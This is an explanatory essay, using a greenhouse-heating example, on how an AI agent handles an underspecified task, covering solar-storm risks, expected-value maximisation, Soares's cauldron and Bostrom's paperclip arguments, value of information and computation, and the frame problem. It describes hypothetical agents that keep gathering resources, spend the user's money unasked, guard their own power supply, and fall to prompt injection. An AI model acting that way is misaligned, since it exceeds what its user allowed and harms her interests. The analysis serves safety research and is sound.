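# What an AI agent takes into account when its narrow task is underspecified

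## What does an underspecified task leave open?

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings and acts in them to reach a goal. People usually give it the goal as a short instruction in everyday language, which leaves most of the situation undescribed. A task is underspecified when its statement leaves open something that changes what the agent should do, such as how sure of success it should be, how long it should continue, what it may spend or what methods it may use. Human helpers fill such gaps from habit, and most things that could in principle spoil a small job never occur to them. An agent may instead look for anything that could affect success. Even for a household job, that can include solar flares, which are a very remote cause but belong to a family of events that, on rare occasions, disturbs electrical equipment.

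The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* notes in its section *Designing Agents* that most tasks are underspecified to some degree, and that a designer cannot fill the gaps arbitrarily. Its example is a robot told to take all of the trash to the garbage can. The robot could take everything it finds to the garbage can, which may be the only way to guarantee that no trash is left behind. The wording allows this, but nobody who gives that order wants it.

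### The greenhouse agent

Suppose a grower keeps trays of seedlings in a small greenhouse with an electric heater that runs on the public grid. Before going away in early spring, she tells an AI agent to "keep the seedlings above 5 °C". The agent reads a thermometer and turns the heater on and off. It also has an internet connection and can order goods on the grower's account.

The agent's objective is the measure of success by which it ranks its options. In machine learning this measure is often a number. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning* describes training as gradually adjusting a model to lower the value of an objective function. The grower gave no number, and several would fit her sentence. The agent could score a night as a success if the temperature never drops to 5 °C and as a failure otherwise, or it could count the minutes spent at or below 5 °C.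 Under the all-or-nothing score, a single reading of 4.9 °C makes the night a failure and leaves the agent no further reason to heat, whereas under the count, heating still helps by limiting the minutes. The grower would surely prefer the count, but she never had occasion to think about it.

An agent's world model is whatever in it predicts how the world behaves and responds to its actions. The greenhouse agent's model must at least predict that the heater warms the air and that glass loses heat quickly on a clear night. It may also cover the power lines that feed the heater and the transformers behind them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes an agent's knowledge from its affordances, meaning the extent of its possible actions. An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. A language model that knows a lot about space weather may control only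 a heater switch, and a crude program that knows only the room temperature may have access to the grower's credit card.

Scope is the set of facts, places, times and means that the person setting a task intends it to involve. For the grower this is presumably the greenhouse, the heater, the local forecast and the days until she comes home. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for the files or sites an agent will have to touch. It proposes that the agent first estimate a task's difficulty, scope and risk, along with its own confidence, then carry out the smallest plan that fits the estimate, widening the scope only if a check fails or its confidence is low. This procedure suits work in which a failed check does little harm, such as programming, where the agent can usually repair the code and run the test again. In the greenhouse, a check that fails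 at three in the morning may mean that the seedlings are already dead, so the agent has some reason to look further ahead.

### What the grower left out

The grower's sentence omits most of what she cares about. A greenhouse that is at 45 °C or on fire is also above 5 °C. She also cares about her electricity bill and the other plants on the bench. In a talk published by the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares illustrates this with the Disney story in which Mickey Mouse has a broom fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop, because the objective left out other things that Mickey valued. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses the example of an order to paint all cars pink. The agent should not run over people who stand between it and a car, and it should not use poisonous paint even if it is cheaper.

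According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar and colleagues, 2024), users of language-model agents are especially likely to leave out what should stay the same. The paper connects this with the frame problem, the difficulty of telling what an action leaves unchanged, and what an agent can ignore, without checking everything. The agent may then complete the task but also change its surroundings in ways the user dislikes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* models the designer and the agent as a principal and an agent with different objectives in a world of limited resources, and analyzes when pursuing an incomplete measure of success becomes counter-productive. Limited resources matter in the greenhouse example because the grower cannot spend the money used for extra heating on anything else.

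The grower's order also leaves out some limits. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* reserves the word "task" for a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded part of space, in a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible fails this definition, since more paperclips are always better. The grower's order implies a place, but it sets no end date and no limit on cost. It also leaves the means open, as orders to agents generally do, and the grower trusted the agent to work them out.

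The grower didn't say how sure the agent must be that her seedlings will survive, which matters most when it considers solar flares. The textbook distinguishes an optimal solution, the best by some measure, from a satisficing one, which is good enough. It also allows for a probable solution, such as a robot that is 80 per cent sure it has picked up three items of trash. If the grower would accept a 5 per cent chance of losing her seedlings, a cause of failure with a chance of one in ten thousand makes almost no difference to the plan. If she wanted the chance of loss below one in a hundred thousand, that cause alone would exceed the limit ten times over, and the agent would have to deal with it. A maximiser, which always picks the option with the highest expected score however small the gain, has no such threshold at which to stop.

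An underspecified task also leaves out plain facts about the situation. The agent does not know how fast the greenhouse cools once the heater stops, whether there is a generator in the shed, or whether a neighbour has a key. No designer could have listed these in advance, and the textbook's 2023 edition observes that an agent able to adapt to complex environments will know much more about the particulars of a situation than its designer. The agent therefore has to gather some of these facts as part of its task.

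The grower can supply a missing limit in one sentence ("spend no more than €20"), but she could never list everything she values. The agent should look up missing facts or ask about them. According to Arbital, one advantage of limited tasks is that an agent can query its user before and during the work, provided it recognises the ambiguity.

### From the Sun to the heater

Solar flares are a fair test of this because the connection is real, though people often describe it wrongly. An eruption on the Sun can send out three things. The travel times below come from *Space Weather 101*, a guide from NOAA's Space Weather Prediction Center, the US forecasting service for solar activity.

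| What leaves the Sun | Time to reach Earth | What it can disturb | Route to the greenhouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation from a flare | About 8 minutes | High-frequency radio | None to speak of |
| Energetic particles | Minutes to hours | Satellites, aircraft electronics, rarely electronics on the ground | A flipped bit in the heater's controller |
| A plasma eruption (coronal mass ejection) | 15 to 96 hours | Power grids, satellite navigation | A blackout |

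NASA's *Solar Storms and Flares* explains that the atmosphere and the magnetic field protect people on the ground from a flare's radiation. Particles pose a more serious risk to electronics. A particle that strikes a chip can switch a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back, and in the greenhouse that bit might be part of the temperature setting at which the controller turns the heater on. Solar particles rarely have effects that reach the ground. Surface detectors picked up a shower of secondary particles from the eruption of 11 November 2025, and *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian centre for solar-terrestrial research (STCE), counts it as only the 77th such event since systematic measurements began in the 1940s. Cosmic rays from deeper space can also flip bits, even without a solar eruption.

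Even after a fault, engineers struggle to determine which particle caused it. On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down in flight, reportedly injuring at least 15 passengers. Airbus (2025) announced that its analysis of a recent event showed that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to flight controls, and the resulting recall covered about 6,000 aircraft. STCE points out that there was no burst of solar particles that day and considers a cosmic ray the more likely cause. Astronomy's *Our planet's electronic vulnerability* (2026) reports similar doubts from space physicists and cites an engineer who says that the only way to identify a bit flip is to rule out every other cause.

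The route through the power grid is longer and better documented. When a cloud of plasma from the Sun meets the Earth's magnetic field, it can set off a magnetic storm. The changing field induces an electric field in the ground, and where the rock conducts poorly, current flows more easily through power lines. USGS's *The Solar Cycle, Geology, and Geoelectric Hazards for Power Grids* (2024) gives the example of a 100-kilometre line in a field of 10 volts per kilometre, which adds up to 1,000 volts. According to the NOAA centre's page *Electric Power Transmission*, the nearly direct current saturates the cores of transformers, which distorts the voltage and can trip protective equipment that should have stayed on.

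A solar storm caused a blackout in Québec in March 1989. According to *In March 1989, Québec experienced a blackout caused by a solar storm*, by the utility Hydro-Québec, the eruption left the Sun on 10 March, and on 13 March the grid went down in less than a minute and stayed down for more than nine hours. Millions of people had no light or heat, according to Space Weather Archive's *The Great Québec Blackout* (2021). An electric heater in a greenhouse would have gone off too.

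Plasma eruptions from the sun, rather than flares, can cut the power. The most energetic eruptions usually come with a flare, but eruptions also occur without one, so an agent that watched only for flares would miss some. Much of the damage depends on the plasma cloud's magnetic direction. A detector about a million miles from Earth measures this direction and gives 15 to 45 minutes of warning. Whether the local grid then fails depends partly on the rock under the lines, another fact the grower did not mention and almost certainly does not know.

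### Four ways to deal with a remote fact

An agent that "takes solar flares into account" could be doing very different things. It may only know about them, as most people who have read about Québec do. This takes almost no effort, and if it doesn't change what the agent does, it doesn't affect the seedlings or the grower's money.

It may also estimate how likely a storm is, how long a blackout would last and how fast the greenhouse would cool, which is usually a waste of effort. A fact is relevant here if it can change which action is best, and if the improvement is large enough to justify the effort of taking the fact into account. Suppose the seedlings are worth €200 and the chance that a magnetic storm kills them on a given night is one in a hundred thousand (both figures are invented). The expected loss is a fifth of a cent, so an agent that spends a cent of computing time on the question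 each night spends more than it could save, even if its reasoning could remove the risk completely. The same kind of calculation would show the maker of a flight computer that the fact is worth considering, so how remote a fact seems from the job is a poor guide to its relevance. Thinking can also do harm indirectly, by delaying action, if the agent is still working on its estimate when the temperature reaches 5 °C.

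The agent first interacts with the outside world when it gathers data. Reading a public space-weather forecast takes a second and bothers nobody, but buying a magnetometer costs the grower money, and repeatedly calling the utility about its grid layout takes up other people's time. Looking for solar data on a space-weather site could also expose the agent to prompt injection, which is text planted in what an agent reads that causes it to disregard its user's instructions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists prompt injection among the conditions that can lead agents to fail.

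Most of the possible harm comes from the agent acting on the fact. It might heat the greenhouse to 40 °C before a predicted storm to store warmth, and kill the seedlings. It might order a diesel generator and run it in a closed space. Some actions could be sensible, such as messaging the grower to ask whether she wants a cheap battery. Arbital would have an agent ask in this way before it takes on any new resource. How much harm the other actions cause depends heavily on what the agent is able to do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists tool access beyond what a task needs as a hazard in itself, and the greenhouse agent has such access. With the heater switch alone it could ruin a few trays of seedlings, but it can also spend the grower's money.

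## Why would a small task lead an agent to solar flares?

A grower who would accept a 5 per cent chance of losing her seedlings has no reason to worry about solar storms, yet her agent may spend her money on a precaution against them, even if it makes no mistake about the physics. If the agent ranks its options by the probability of success, it has a reason to act as long as some option raises that probability. Once it has dealt with the likely causes of failure, only unlikely ones such as solar storms remain.

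### The cauldron argument

In the story of Mickey Mouse and the broom, the workshop floods partly because of what Mickey left out of the objective. Soares (2017) points to a second cause in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk he gave at Google as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He describes the broom as a program with a scoring function, which might give 1 point if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. The program can predict the expected score of any action open to the broom. A real program has no time to evaluate every action, so it searches for a while and picks one with a relatively high expected score.

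Under this program, a full cauldron already gets the highest possible score, so extra water earns the broom nothing. But the broom can't be certain that the cauldron is full, so its expected score is the probability that it is, and any action that raises this probability raises the expected score. If the broom puts the probability at 99.9 per cent and has resources to spare, it will look for ways to use them to raise it further. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so the broom fetches another pail. Soares concludes that a goal that looks limited becomes open-ended when a program maximises its expected value.

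Arbital makes the case stricter by requiring the cauldron to be at least 90 per cent full by 1 p.m., so the goal now has a place, a time and a maximum score. The broom still finds more to do, because its cameras may be faulty or its memory wrong. The entry cites Cromwell's Rule, the advice never to assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to a matter of fact. If the probability of a full cauldron never reaches 1, there is always a slightly better plan that takes more effort, up to the most the broom can make. The deadline doesn't limit how much effort the broom makes before 1 p.m.

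The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the same pattern five years before Soares, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it tests whether they meet the specification, then tests again in case the first test was wrong. Each test adds less than the one before, but the agent keeps testing, and gathers more resources for it, as long as no other action has a higher expected value. *Superintelligence 12*, which summarises a chapter of his later book, gives a version with ten paperclips as an example of "infrastructure profusion", in which an agent diverts most resources to infrastructure for its goal. The 2012 argument applies only if the agent can get the extra resources without giving up anything that matters to it, a condition the greenhouse case depends on heavily.

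An agent that maximises the chance of success also has to consider what could disable it. Soares borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot goes to the supermarket for milk and takes the safer of two routes. The robot does this because it can't deliver the milk if it is destroyed, not because it fears death. If the greenhouse agent's computer runs on the same mains supply as the heater, a blackout would stop both, so the agent has a reason to look into its own power supply, which the grower never mentioned.

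Soares adds that a program with a limited goal can contain parts that maximise something else, such as efficient use of memory. In the greenhouse, this might be a forecasting component whose developer told it to reduce its errors as far as possible. It could keep collecting weather data, including data on space weather, even if the agent as a whole had a sensible stopping point.

### The risks that remain

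Suppose four things can spoil a night in the greenhouse. The probabilities are invented, and the last two columns show what happens if the agent makes the first three causes 10,000 times less likely.

| Cause of failure | Chance per night | Share of total | Chance after precautions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater breaks | 1 in 100 | 71% | 1 in 1 million | 42% |
| Door stays open | 3 in 1,000 | 21% | 3 in 10 million | 12.5% |
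| Local power cut | 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 1 in 10 million | 4% |
| Solar-storm outage | 1 in 1 million | 0.007% | 1 in 1 million | 42% |
| Any of these | about 1.4 in 100 | 100% | 2.4 in 1 million | 100% |

The totals add the four risks and ignore the rare night when two things go wrong at once. An agent looking for the largest improvement would deal with the heater first, as any sensible person would. Two heaters that fail independently, each on one night in 100, both fail on one night in 10,000. Three fail together on one night in a million, which is the 10,000-fold reduction in the table. A spring and a sensor might reduce the risk from the door by as much, and a battery might do the same for short power cuts. The storm then accounts for about 42 per cent of the remaining risk, although it is no more likely than before and the grower is no more worried about it.

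If the ordinary risks add up to R, the storm risk is s, and precautions divide the ordinary risks by k, the storm's share is

s / (s + R/k).

With the figures above, the storm's share is 0.7 per cent after a 100-fold reduction, 6.7 per cent after a 1,000-fold reduction and half after a 14,000-fold reduction.

Spare parts protect against independent faults but help much less when a single cause disables all of them. Three heaters on the same mains supply all go off in a blackout. The battery would also help in a solar storm, but only while its charge lasts, and it might have run out during the Québec blackout. The table assumes that local power cuts are short and storm outages are long. Solar storms are therefore typical of the risks that remain after an agent has bought a lot of spare equipment.

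The table also leaves out many things that would matter more than the storm. If the thermometer sticks on one night in 100,000, that risk is ten times as large as the storm's, and the agent should buy a second thermometer before it considers the storm. It may also be wrong about the heaters, since nobody knows a heater's failure rate to within one in a million. Arbital's broom likewise starts by doubting its own cameras and memory. A maximiser would presumably reach solar storms only after many more ordinary problems, but it has no reason to stop before then.

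### How the missing limits widen the task

The grower didn't say how much the agent may spend. Suppose her trays are worth €2,000, ten times the value assumed earlier, and the agent's score is the value of the surviving seedlings minus its costs. Spending a euro is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of loss by at least 1 in 2,000. A second heater that costs €50 and reduces the nightly risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 saves an expected €19.80 a night, so it pays for itself within three nights. A third heater at the same price saves about 20 cents a night and takes about 250 nights to pay for itself.

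On a ten-night job, an agent that counts its costs would therefore stop at two heaters. It never reaches the last columns of the table, and the storm remains a negligible part of its risk. An agent whose score leaves out money buys the third heater and probably a fourth. Soares quotes Russell's observation that when an objective depends on only some of a system's variables, optimisation often sets the others, which here include the grower's bank balance, to extreme values.

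The missing end date matters because it determines how long a purchase has to pay for itself. Complete protection against solar storms would save €0.002 a night on average (€2,000 times one in a million), or two cents over ten nights. A €100 device that protected against nothing else would need 50,000 nights, or about 137 years, to recover its price. Without an end date, the agent can keep adding up the savings, and if it gives distant nights as much weight as tonight, even this device eventually becomes worth buying.

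A longer job also makes more facts relevant. The agent can ignore the heater's age and next winter's electricity prices over ten nights, but not over ten years. The chance of at least one storm outage rises too, from one in 100,000 over ten nights to about one in 2,700 over a year.

The grower also never said how sure the agent should be. Given the risks in the table, a risk limit of 2 per cent a night would require no precautions, whereas the storm alone would use up a limit of one in a million. Cromwell's Rule implies that, without a limit, the agent always has some risk left to reduce. According to Arbital, a threshold of 95 per cent would let the broom stop, though such remedies have their own difficulties.

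### What a forecast is worth

An agent can also look for information before it buys protection. The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do if it learns a fact before acting. Bostrom gives the usual definition, the expected value of the best decisions made with the information minus the expected value of the best decisions made without it. In symbols, for a question X with possible answers x,

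V(X) = Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ E[U | a, x] − maxₐ E[U | a],

where P(x) is the probability of each answer, a stands for an action and U for the agent's score. In the first term the agent learns the answer and then picks the best action for it. In the second it has to pick one action to cover every case.

It follows that information never has negative value in this model, and that a fact that will never change a decision has zero value. Bostrom points out that the model is idealised. For example, it assumes that the agent doesn't value knowledge for its own sake and that other agents can't see what it knows. It also leaves out the resources needed to get the information, which the agent has to subtract from the information's value.

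Suppose the greenhouse agent can rent a generator for €100 a night, and that the generator would save the seedlings in any storm outage. Without a forecast, the agent doesn't rent, because €100 is far more than the expected loss of €0.002 a night. A perfect forecast would change this decision on one night in a million, when the agent would pay €100 instead of losing €2,000. Saving €1,900 one night in a million makes the forecast worth €0.0019 a night. A real forecast is worth less, partly because the final warning may come too late for a rental firm to deliver a generator.

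The same calculation for local power cuts, at a probability of one in 1,000, gives €1.90 a night. Only the probability differs, since the remedy and the loss are the same. An agent with a minute to spare should check the utility's outage notices rather than the space-weather forecast.

The result changes if the score counts only the probability of success. Renting a generator then raises the score by at least a millionth, and the rental price doesn't lower it, so the agent rents one every night. The forecast is worthless to this agent too, but only because it would rent the generator whatever the forecast was.

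Forecasts become useful again if the precaution carries a risk. Suppose batteries already cover local power cuts, and running the generator starts a fire that kills the seedlings on one night in 100,000. Running it every night would do ten times as much harm as the storms it guards against, but running it only on the night of a storm would remove almost all the storm risk. A perfect forecast would therefore raise the probability of success by almost one in a million. The agent that pays its costs would dismiss so small an improvement, but this agent has a reason to follow space weather every night.

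The fire risk also limits the cauldron argument, since drastic precautions often add more risk than they remove. Workers who deliver a generator may leave the door open, and a utility that receives hundreds of calls about its transformers may block the agent's account. An agent that cares only about the seedlings and estimates these dangers correctly has good reason not to order the generator. But reading a free forecast or testing the thermometer again adds hardly any risk, so a careful maximiser would probably use its spare effort for gathering information and checking, much as Bostrom's agent does with its paperclips.

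### What thinking costs

Even if the agent already had all its data, it would need time and computing power to interpret them. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea of choosing computations by their expected benefit to 1968, when James Matheson adapted it from the theory of information value and I. J. Good independently proposed it for chess programs. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed the idea into a theory they called metareasoning, and published *Principles of metareasoning* (1991).

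The theory treats each piece of thinking as an action that changes only the agent's beliefs. As *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) explains, the value of a computation is the expected increase in the agent's utility minus the cost, usually in time or energy. If the agent can do only one more computation c before it acts, this is

VOC(c) = E[best expected score after c] − best expected score now − cost(c).

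The agent should carry out the computation with the highest value, and when none has a positive value, it should stop thinking and act. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives a fuller definition of this value that also counts the benefit of the best later computations and the resources they use.

This is the value of information applied to the agent's own thinking. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes the result of a computation as an internal piece of information, unlike a forecast, which comes from outside the agent. The greenhouse agent may have read about transformers and the rock under the power lines but never combined these facts into a probability that the heater will shut off.

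Hay and colleagues prove that if every computation costs the same, the average number an ideal agent performs can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Perfect information about the storm is worth €0.0019 a night. If a computation costs a hundredth of a cent, the agent should do at most 19 on average. At one cent each, the limit falls below one, so the agent should do none.

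This limit applies only to the average. In one of the paper's examples, an agent compares an option with a known success rate of one half to an option whose rate is either one third or two thirds. It simulates the uncertain option repeatedly, and another simulation is worth running as long as successes and failures stay roughly even. The agent eventually stops with probability one, but no fixed number of simulations is certain to be enough. It may therefore do more computation than the decision was worth, even if each simulation was reasonable at the time.

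A simpler rule is to think further only if the next computation is likely to be worthwhile by itself. According to Hay and colleagues, this tends to stop the agent too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change a decision. Suppose the agent is deciding whether to work out how long the battery would last, and then how long a storm outage would last. Neither figure alone would change its plan, but together they might show that the seedlings will freeze. In the greenhouse, skipping these calculations costs a fraction of a cent on average, so the simple rule is probably good enough, but the maker of a flight computer would want a rule that looks further ahead.

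Choosing what to think about also takes computing power. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* notes that in many settings a good reasoner will probably do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, since it would have reached the same solution with less computation. The agent therefore needs a rough rule for ignoring the storm, because carefully calculating whether to think about it could take more computing power than the answer is worth. Bostrom likewise notes that an agent may prefer to have less knowledge and intelligence when these use a lot of resources. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

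This cost restrains an agent only if it lowers the agent's score. The grower pays for the computing, but if that bill doesn't count in the objective, the agent has reason to pursue any thought that might improve the plan until the night is over. It could study transformers until morning, provided it can control the heater at the same time.

### Do trained agents maximise?

The calculations so far assume an agent that compares expected scores. Soares's broom does this because Mickey programmed it to, but developers produce most current agents by training. They reward good results and adjust the model to produce more of them, and the trained model may not contain a scoring function for ranking its options.

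The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests that a goal may have a definite meaning only at a small scale. On this view, the greenhouse agent learns something like "keep the seedlings warm", along with the usual steps for doing it, and never turns that goal into "make the probability of survival as high as possible". Human behaviour lends this some support. The grower may have looked after seedlings every spring and read about solar storms without ever connecting the two. If so, she went without a generator because she never considered one, not because she calculated that it was too expensive.

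People also have reasons to stop that an agent may lack. Soares notes that a person would get bored of searching for better ways to fill a cauldron, whereas a program can search forever unless somebody designs it to stop. Another hour the grower spends checking the heater is also an hour less for her family, while an agent with one job has no competing demands. But this doesn't show that a trained agent would carry on. A language model learns from human writing, which describes many small jobs that people finish and then leave alone, and it could well pick up the same habit.

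A more serious reply is that a goal may look small only because the agent has had few options. Soares compares training to natural selection, which favoured only reproductive success. Humans came to value friendship, good food and other things that accompanied reproductive success in their ancestors' surroundings, and they now use birth control. He expects a trained system to end up with a goal that fits the developers' aims during training but may diverge sharply from them in new surroundings or when many more actions become available. An agent that has only ever switched a heater on and off might behave differently once it has an internet connection and the grower's credit card.

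But this comparison also weakens the cauldron argument. If training doesn't reliably give an agent the developers' objective, there is little reason to assume that the agent will maximise the probability of exactly what the grower asked for. Natural selection optimised for one thing about as consistently as a process can, yet the people it produced mostly don't maximise anything.

The argument applies even to an agent that considers only some of its possible actions, as Soares's broom does. The broom floods the workshop because it keeps searching after success is very likely, takes an extra step for a tiny gain, and has no downside to weigh against that gain. A rather poor planner with these habits would also keep adding precautions, while a brilliant planner that stopped at the first adequate plan would not. The dispute is therefore largely about what an agent does when it is already 99.9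 per cent sure of success, and researchers can test this without settling whether the agent really has an objective.

Some critics object to how people get from useful behaviour to maximising. An agent that keeps a greenhouse warm for months has to cope with broken heaters, late deliveries and sudden frosts, so it can fairly be said to work towards an outcome. But the most informative fact about the agent is that it learned to look after greenhouses in an ordinary way. People ignore this fact if they conclude that the agent will go to extremes because most conceivable agents that work towards outcomes would. The usual answer is that ordinary behaviour in training is weak evidence about unfamiliar situations. That is a good answer for a magnetic storm or a week-long blackout, but a much weaker one for a quiet night when the heater is working.

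Other researchers argue that hard tasks in the real world select for wide-ranging planning, whatever the developers intended. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* presents this view in a partly fictional dialogue with the researcher John Wentworth. In the dialogue, he says that consequentialism, which here means choosing actions by their expected results, is a fairly simple and effective way to reach goals, so systems that pursue goals efficiently will tend to resemble it. He claims, for example, that most workable plans for curing cancer would involve acquiring resources. This problem arises in the search for a plan, so it would also affect a system that only writes plans for people to carry out.

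Ngo replies in the comments by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks: beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, founding a billion-dollar company, and taking over the galaxy. He considers the argument clearly wrong for chess and very likely wrong for the poem, but would grant it for the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, so something else must explain where between the poem and the galaxy it starts to hold. Ngo agrees that highly agentic systems, which plan and act over a wide range, would do these tasks better. But he denies that such systems are necessary to do the tasks very well, so he doubts that training for good performance has to produce them.

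Another commenter suggests that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the rest of the world. The greenhouse isn't isolated, since it has a power line and the agent can order goods, but the task is very easy. A thermostat does most of it without planning, so training on this task alone would hardly favour an agent that thinks about the Sun. But the grower is probably using a general agent whose developers also trained it on difficult work, such as long programming projects, where foreseeing unusual obstacles helps.

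The selection argument then applies to her seedlings indirectly, through abilities the agent acquired elsewhere. Those abilities probably let it work out how a solar eruption could leave a heater cold. The argument is much weaker evidence that the agent will do so on an ordinary night, because that also depends on whether training taught it to match its effort to the size of the job.

Chess programs search through moves and evaluate the results, and they come closer to maximising than most software. But they don't account for power cuts, because they represent only the board and the pieces. One commenter objects that an arbitrarily powerful optimiser whose only aim was to beat the grandmaster would collect computing power to rule out errors, protect its servers and perhaps drug its opponent. Ngo answers that everyone agrees such a system would be dangerous, and that he is asking about systems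 people can build. Chess programs are one example showing that strong optimisation for winning isn't enough to make an agent consider solar flares. The agent also needs a world model in which the Sun can affect its score, and a greenhouse agent built on a language model has probably already been trained on text about the Québec blackout.

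## How can an agent know something is irrelevant without considering it?

An agent that has read about the Québec blackout needs a way to leave it out of its plans on an ordinary night. If the agent first works out whether a solar storm could matter, it has already done part of the work it meant to avoid, and it would have to do the same for everything else it has read about. Computer scientists ran into a small version of this problem in the 1960s, when they tried to describe the effects of actions in formal logic.

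### The frame problem in logic

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. They wanted a program to prove that a series of actions would reach a goal, which required a rule for the effects of each action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses two rules to show why this isn't enough. Under one, painting an object gives it a new colour, and under the other, moving an object gives it a new position. If somebody paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden, the rules imply that it is in the garden, but not that it is blue. This is because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

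The obvious fix is to add a rule for each property an action doesn't change. Logicians call these rules frame axioms. Since most actions don't change most properties, M actions and N properties require almost M × N of them. A greenhouse agent with 20 possible actions and 100 properties to track would need nearly 2,000 rules such as "ordering compost doesn't open the door".

A much shorter approach is to assume that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. This is the common-sense law of inertia, and classical logic can't express it. In classical logic a new premise never removes an old conclusion, whereas inertia has exceptions that nobody can list beforehand. Moving an object doesn't change its colour, for example, unless it lands in a pot of paint. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion.

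In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that these logics could fail on a simple story, now called the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a victim. By inertia, the gun should stay loaded during the wait and the victim should stay alive, but firing a loaded gun kills the victim, so both can't be true. A logic that only minimizes exceptions allows two outcomes, one in which the victim dies and one in which the gun somehow unloads itself during the wait, because each contains one exception.

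Later methods avoid this. One of them, which Raymond Reiter developed, uses a single formula for each property:

F holds after action a ⇔ a makes F true, or F held before and a does not make F false.

The heater is on after an action if the action switched it on, or if it was already on and the action didn't switch it off. With rules like this, the agent needs about 100 formulas instead of nearly 2,000 frame axioms. A full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, uncertain effects, continuous change and indirect consequences, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved. McCarthy (1985) had already called it essentially solved, and he wanted a different name for the wider problem that philosophers had begun discussing.

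Reiter's formula works only if somebody has listed everything that can switch the heater off. If nobody thought of a blackout, the program will prove that the heater stays on all night.

### Conditions without end

The missing blackout is an example of the qualification problem, which concerns what must be true for an action to work. This differs from the frame problem, which concerns what stays the same after an action. The usual example of the qualification problem is crossing a river in a rowing boat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Somebody can always think of another condition to add.

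Switching on the greenhouse heater warms the air if the mains supply works, the fuse is intact, no mouse has bitten through the cable and the controller still holds the right temperature setting. A solar storm could cut the mains supply, and a stray particle could corrupt the setting. A grower listing what could go wrong would include neither, and a more careful grower's list would be longer but still incomplete.

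McCarthy's *Circumscription* proposes that a program should make a conjecture instead of completing the list. The program assumes that the facts it has are all the relevant ones, and that the only relevant objects are those whose existence follows from these facts. If it knows of nothing wrong with the heater, it concludes that the heater will work. It can then carry out its plan immediately or first look for facts that would require a change. Pollock's *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World* offers a related solution to both problems based on defeasible reasoning, in which the agent draws a conclusion and gives it up if a good reason against it appears.

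This is an achievement, because the agent can draw a conclusion without first ruling out mice and magnetic storms one by one. But it still has to decide whether to act on its conjecture or look further. An agent that heats seedlings and one that runs an incubator for premature babies could have the same facts about the mains and make the same conjecture, but only the second would have a good reason to check it. Whether to check depends on the value of information, and so on probabilities and losses, which these logics leave out.

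### Three robots and a bomb

The philosopher Daniel Dennett told a story about the wider problem in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the key, sees that the battery is on a wagon and pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this, but it didn't work out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

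Its designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting. It has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. Their next robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room doing nothing, and when the designers shout at it to act, it answers that it is "busily ignoring some thousands of implications". It is still adding to its list of implications to ignore when the bomb goes off.

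R2D1 usually gets the attention because it could label everything correctly and still fail. A robot with a million beliefs that labels one every thousandth of a second would need about 17 minutes to label them all. That is too long with a bomb in the room but might be acceptable in a greenhouse. The labels also depend on one another. The type of rock under the power lines matters to the seedlings only if the heater runs on the mains, so a thorough robot would also have to examine pairs of beliefs. A million beliefs make about 500 billion pairs, which would take almost 16 years to examine at the same speed.

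Dennett thinks that people face the same demand without noticing it. To make a midnight snack, he has to know that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle, and that he can't spread mayonnaise with the hand that is holding the jar. He estimates that a person knows trillions of such things, including that opening a refrigerator doesn't cause a nuclear disaster in the kitchen. People can't store them all as separate sentences and search through them, since they have to act within seconds. He offers no solution, and he regards the problem as a discovery about minds in general, made by artificial intelligence researchers.

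### Can anything bear on anything?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that any belief could turn out to bear on any other, much as a scientist may find evidence for a theory in an apparently unrelated field. Philosophers call such reasoning informationally unencapsulated, meaning that no limit set in advance restricts what information it can use. Solar storms are a good example. Before anyone had studied currents in the ground, a belief about the Sun would have seemed unrelated to a belief about an electric heater.

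Fodor called the resulting difficulty "Hamlet's problem", the problem of when to stop thinking. Relevance depends on the job, so telling an agent to think only about what is relevant doesn't solve the problem. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the relevant result is a cup it can fill if it is making tea, but a bare shelf if it is cleaning the cupboard. The agent must therefore recognise its situation before it can tell what is relevant, but to recognise the situation it must pick out the relevant features. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw an infinite regress in this, since each context makes sense only within a broader one.

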